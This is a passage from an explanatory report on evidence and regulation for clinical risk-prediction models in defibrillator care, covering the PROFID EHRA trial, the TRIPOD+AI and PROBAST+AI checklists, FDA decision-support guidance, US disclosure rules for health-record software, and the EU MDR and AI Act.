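PROFID, the European project behind the pooled analysis of 20 data sets, originally planned to test whether a risk model could be used to decide who gets a defibrillator. *The PROFID project* (Dagres, Peek and colleagues, 2020) describes two trials totalling about 3,920 heart attack survivors. One would have enrolled people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less but a low predicted risk of sudden death, to see whether they could safely go without a defibrillator. The other would have enrolled people with a higher ejection fraction but a high predicted risk, to see whether a defibrillator helped them.

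The project's models then predicted sudden death poorly, and the team changed the trial, according to *Implementation of personalised risk prediction and prevention of sudden cardiac death*, the project's progress report to the European Union on CORDIS. The new trial, PROFID EHRA, evaluates the defibrillator rather than a prediction model. It enrols heart attack survivors with heart failure symptoms and an ejection fraction of 35% or less, whatever their predicted risk, and randomly assigns them to drugs alone or drugs plus a defibrillator. The main outcome is death from any cause, and the trial tests whether drugs alone are worse by no more than a preset margin.

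If the team had kept its first plan, a model with a C-index near 0.5 would have picked a "low-risk" group much like any other group of recipients. If those patients had done well without a device, doctors might have credited the model with identifying them, even though almost any patients with weak hearts would have done as well.

Defibrillators themselves also need a new trial against drugs alone. The two trials that made them routine are more than 20 years old, and drugs have improved since. *Economic evaluation protocol for the PRevention Of sudden cardiac death* (Qian, Rojas Roque and colleagues, 2026) reports that appropriate shocks have fallen from nearly 17% of recipients a year to between 1% and 3%. If the new trial shows that drugs alone are no worse, doctors will no longer need a model to decide which of these patients can go without a device. If defibrillators still save lives,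 researchers could use the trial data to test whether a model predicts who benefits, because the data will include patients assigned at random, rather than by a doctor, to go without a device. Registries lack such data.

The trial's results are probably years away. Enrolment began in November 2023, and by 20 October 2025 the trial had 256 of its planned 3,595 patients, at 83 of 180 planned sites. It was still recruiting in March 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Prevention Of Sudden Cardiac Death After Myocardial Infarction by Defibrillator Implantation*. DecenTrialz's *Prevention of sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction by defibrillator implantation* lists an end date of 30 November 2027. To enrol everyone by then, the trial would have needed about 130 patients a month from October 2025, compared with an average of 11 a month before that, and the last patients would still need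 follow-up.

### When a trial is needed

A trial is most justified when a wrong decision could cause serious, irreversible harm. If a model's error leads doctors not to replace the 69-year-old patient's generator, the first sign of the error may be his death. A clinic might not notice a pattern either, because it would see few such deaths and could not tell which ones a new generator would have prevented. PROFID EHRA won't settle whether to replace his generator, because he has had a defibrillator for six years with no treated arrhythmia and so differs from someone receiving a first one.

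Weaker evidence than a randomised trial may be enough when a model is used only to choose who gets an extra clinic visit, because its mistakes do little harm and the clinic can switch it off the same day. External tests and a silent run would reasonably justify trying it, although they cannot show that the extra visits help. The same applies to a model used to select patients for an ultrasound scan, since the scan will reveal most false alarms before anyone starts treatment.

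Sepsis alerts are somewhere in between. One unnecessary dose of antibiotics seldom does lasting harm, but hundreds of hospitals use these models, so small harms and benefits add up. Trials are also easier to run for sepsis alerts than for defibrillators, because sepsis is common in hospitals and outcomes appear within weeks.

### The case against requiring trials for every model

Trials that measure deaths have to be very large. Detecting an effect like the one in Taiwan would require 24,000 patients, and a hospital that implants 150 defibrillators a year would take 160 years to recruit them. Researchers have published hundreds of models for cardiovascular disease alone, too many to test them all this way.

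Waiting to adopt a model can also lead to avoidable deaths. If the Taiwanese alert works as well as the trial suggests, a hospital with 10,000 similar patients a year would have about 70 more deaths for each year it waited. The argument against waiting is much weaker for a model that hasn't been tested in a trial, because nobody knows whether it would save anyone, and useless alerts take staff away from other patients.

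A model can also change before a trial of it finishes. UKGRIS enrolled its first patient in March 2017 and published its results in June 2023. If a trial of Epic's sepsis model had started when the model was released in 2018 and taken as long, its results would have come out in 2024, two years after the second version of the model.

A new version of a model doesn't always need a new trial. If a silent run shows that it flags nearly the same patients at about the same time, and staff respond to it the same way, the earlier trial's result probably still applies. If it flags different patients, or flags them much earlier, that result is a poor guide, because the treatment may not work as well for them.

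Some of the cost is also avoidable. UKGRIS took its outcomes from national hospital and death records instead of following up each patient, although no experts checked the events as a result. A hospital group that cannot introduce a model everywhere at once could randomise the order in which its wards get it.

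## What reporting standards and regulators require

Few models go through a randomised trial, so patients depend mostly on the standards that journals, reviewers and regulators apply. These standards separately cover whether researchers reported a study fully, whether they conducted it well, and whether anyone may market or use the model. The Berlin defibrillator study was open about its methods but had too few patients by its own calculation. Chiba and colleagues state that their model is for research only and that no regulator has approved it.

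### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaces a 2015 version written mainly for regression.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging a study, 16 on the quality of a model's development and 18 on the risk of bias in its testing. Bias here means a systematic error that makes performance look better or worse than it is. Assessors also rate applicability, which is how well the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

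| Matter | What authors report under TRIPOD+AI | What assessors judge under PROBAST+AI | The Berlin study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Its definition and time horizon, how and when it was assessed, and any blinding | Whether the assessment was appropriate, alike for all patients and made without knowledge of the predictors | Specialists reviewed tracings, but the label had no fixed time horizon |
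| Time zero | How and when each predictor was measured | Whether each predictor would be available when the model is used | Some readings were the last before therapy, which no doctor could identify in advance |
| Sample size | How the team chose it and why it is sufficient | Whether it was reasonable | 514 patients, against a calculated minimum of 1,697 |
| Calibration | Every performance measure and plot used | Whether the team evaluated calibration, discrimination and net benefit appropriately | Curve, slope, intercept and Brier score |
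| External data | How the test patients and their data differ from those used in development | Whether testing went beyond the training patients and avoided leakage | A third site, with data collected by the same rules |

Neither tool makes an external test compulsory. A sound cross-validation is enough to satisfy the PROBAST+AI question about testing beyond the training data.

### What a completed checklist does not prove

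The Berlin team met the TRIPOD+AI item on sample size by publishing its calculation and the shortfall, but a PROBAST+AI assessor would probably still answer "no" on the basis of those numbers. The paper also gives implantation as its index time, yet uses heart tracings and device readings from just before therapy. Chiba and colleagues report that the tracings were about equally old in both groups, counting back from therapy or the last follow-up. This makes it less likely that patients with therapy just had more recent tracings, but it does not resolve the mismatch with the stated index time.

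The Zagreb team followed a checklist from the European Heart Rhythm Association (EHRA) for AI studies in arrhythmia care, and openly reported using length of follow-up as a predictor, which is a serious flaw. Like TRIPOD+AI, the EHRA checklist can help readers find such flaws, but completing it doesn't remove them. Collins and colleagues, who wrote TRIPOD+AI, warn that it is not a tool for appraising quality and does not prescribe methods.

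If PROBAST+AI rates a model at low risk of bias, readers can believe its performance estimate, but the model may still perform poorly, as the Dutch model of appropriate shocks did.

Poor reporting can also hide good work. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review about a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the older version of PROBAST. Many of the included studies omitted details such as safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected the new version to measure missing information more than demonstrated bias.

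### Which software the FDA regulates

In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions can be a medical device, which puts it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law excludes some of it. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from sensors such as electrocardiogram leads.
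2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct or replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding.

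The first criterion matters most for defibrillator models. The FDA counts an electrocardiogram waveform as a pattern, so a model that uses the raw tracing, as Kolk and colleagues' does, is a device. Even five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor count as a pattern. A rhythm diagnosis that a clinician has written on a report, however, counts as medical information. The guidance has no defibrillator example, and it is unclear how the FDA would treat a count of short tachycardias from a defibrillator's log.

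A risk score may not meet the third criterion, because the FDA regards a single specific output as a directive. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would not enforce device requirements where only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device. At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that this policy can cover a single risk score. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

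Time pressure can also bring a model under regulation, because a hurried doctor cannot check the software's reasoning and may simply follow its output. The FDA would not regulate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. It would also regulate software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, which appears to describe the alerts many hospitals already use. However, the official added at the town hall that a 24-hour prediction does not automatically make a program subject to regulation.

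It is hard to tell whether the FDA would enforce its device rules for models used in defibrillator follow-up. The agency would not enforce them for a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if the program draws on clinical facts and published evidence. But it treats a program that predicts heart failure hospitalizations from daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure as a time-critical device. A model that updates a patient's arrhythmia risk whenever the defibrillator sends new data looks more like the second program.

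The FDA also recommends that developers describe the training data, the validation results and any missing inputs in plain language. One of its examples is software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA classifies it as a device because the developer does not tell doctors which inputs the software used, what drove its advice, or whether the development and test data were independent. This classification does not depend on an accuracy figure.

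### Evidence and planned updates for regulated software

A company that wants to sell regulated software usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. If no similar device exists, or the risk is very high, the company must provide more evidence. Neither route automatically requires a randomised trial.

The FDA now offers less general advice on clinical evidence for such software. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. Its decision-support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still refers readers to an international document on the same subject. That document describes three kinds of evidence: an established link between the software's output and the patient's condition, proof that the software processes its inputs correctly, and proof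 that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. More advice may follow, since AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Models also need updating, and a major change to a regulated device can require a new application. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company states which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. For example, a plan might allow yearly recalibration on new registry patients if the updated model meets preset limits on separate test data. Switching from predicting shocks to predicting death would be a new use and would need a new application.

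### What health-record software must disclose

Separate US rules cover the software that hospitals use for health records. The government certifies this software under a programme that is voluntary for its makers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review.

Since the end of 2024, the HTI-1 rule has required companies that supply a predictive model as part of certified software to give users a description of it. The description must include the model's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, who paid for it, and details of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule covers simple regression as well as newer methods, because its definition includes any model that learns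 relationships from training data.

*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from ONC, which runs the programme, would remove these disclosures entirely. A hospital could still ask for the same information in its contract with the supplier, though a small hospital has little bargaining power.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 counts software intended for prediction or prognosis as a medical device, and it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body normally has to assess it before sale. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model for choosing who gets an extra clinic visit might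 stay in class IIa, while one for deciding who goes without a defibrillator could be in class III.

The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the software is in use. As in the United States, the evaluation doesn't always require a randomised trial.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Providers must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, design for human oversight, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. The systems' data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This requirement should cover outcome labels, although the Act does not specify how to audit them. Like the FDA, EU law lets a provider describe planned changes in advance so that they do not trigger a new assessment.

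As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply directly. Anyone planning a product around the 2027 date should therefore check the text in force.

### A hospital that builds its own model

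Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own defibrillator registry. The model uses age, kidney function, ejection fraction and rhythm diagnoses from clinicians' reports to estimate the five-year risk of appropriate therapy. Cardiologists use the estimate to decide who gets extra visits.

| Requirement | Does it bind the hospital? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and the EHRA checklist | Only if a journal, a funder or the hospital itself insists | A hospital that never publishes may never face the questions |
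| FDA device rules | The FDA would probably not enforce them for this version | How far they reach a model that the hospital never sells |
| US disclosure rules for certified software | No, because they bind the supplier for models it provides | Doctors may learn less about their own hospital's model than about a bought one |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, with an exemption from most of it for in-house devices | No notified body checks the model |
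| EU AI Act | Probably not as a high-risk system while the in-house exemption applies | The Act's test depends on outside assessment, which in-house devices do not need |

To qualify for the European exemption, a hospital must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, publish a declaration and review its experience with the model. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It loses the exemption if it transfers the model to a separate legal entity, such as a neighbouring hospital.

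Small changes to the model could alter its regulatory status in the United States. It would fail the first criterion if it analyzed the electrical tracings stored in the defibrillator, and it would probably fail the fourth if it warned of an arrhythmia expected within hours.

Using the same score for a more dangerous purpose might not change whether the software meets the four criteria. If cardiologists used it to decide which patients' generators not to replace, an error could kill a patient, but the decision would not be time-critical because they would have weeks to make it. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device, and the government can withdraw the exclusion from software likely to cause serious harm. It is uncertain whether either safeguard would apply to this model before a patient was harmed.

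In RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. His proposal may not help patients at small hospitals outside the academic system, which have the fewest staff for testing and monitoring.

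### Stricter evidence or lighter rules

Much of the case for lighter rules is about cost and delay. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January 2026 guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the previous version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions that were not in the law. Under that version, according to Covington, developers seemed to need a list of options for every case, even when only one made clinical sense. Changing that was reasonable, since adding unsuitable options to a list would not have made anyone safer.

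The argument against mandatory disclosure is weaker. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the government gives two reasons for dropping the requirement: it has not been shown to be clinically useful, and White House policy favors deregulation. But the requirement had been in force for only about a year when the government proposed to drop it, which left little time to show that it was useful. A description of the training data may also help the committee that chooses a model more than the doctors who later see its predictions.

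Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI when they review software based on a prediction model. They cite reviews that found most published models to be of poor quality, with performance estimates at high risk of bias, and they describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated. Using PROBAST+AI would take little extra work, because its questions already exist and a reviewer could answer them from a well-reported study, but it would not cover models that regulators never review.

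The FDA (2026) also sought comments in August on generative AI, which produces text or images. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. But it supports judging devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do. The AMA, which represents American doctors, also wants oversight to depend on risk and to protect patients. Under risk-based oversight, a registry model used to decide whether to withhold a defibrillator would need more evidence than one used to schedule clinic visits.

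The American exclusion relies instead on a doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation. This works well when software matches a patient to a published guideline, which the doctor can read, but less well for a model trained on a registry. A cardiologist could read an accurate plain-language summary of the Berlin model and still not notice that the timing of its predictors depended on the outcome. Someone would have to examine how the team assembled its data to find this, and no American rule would require that for the hospital's five-year model.
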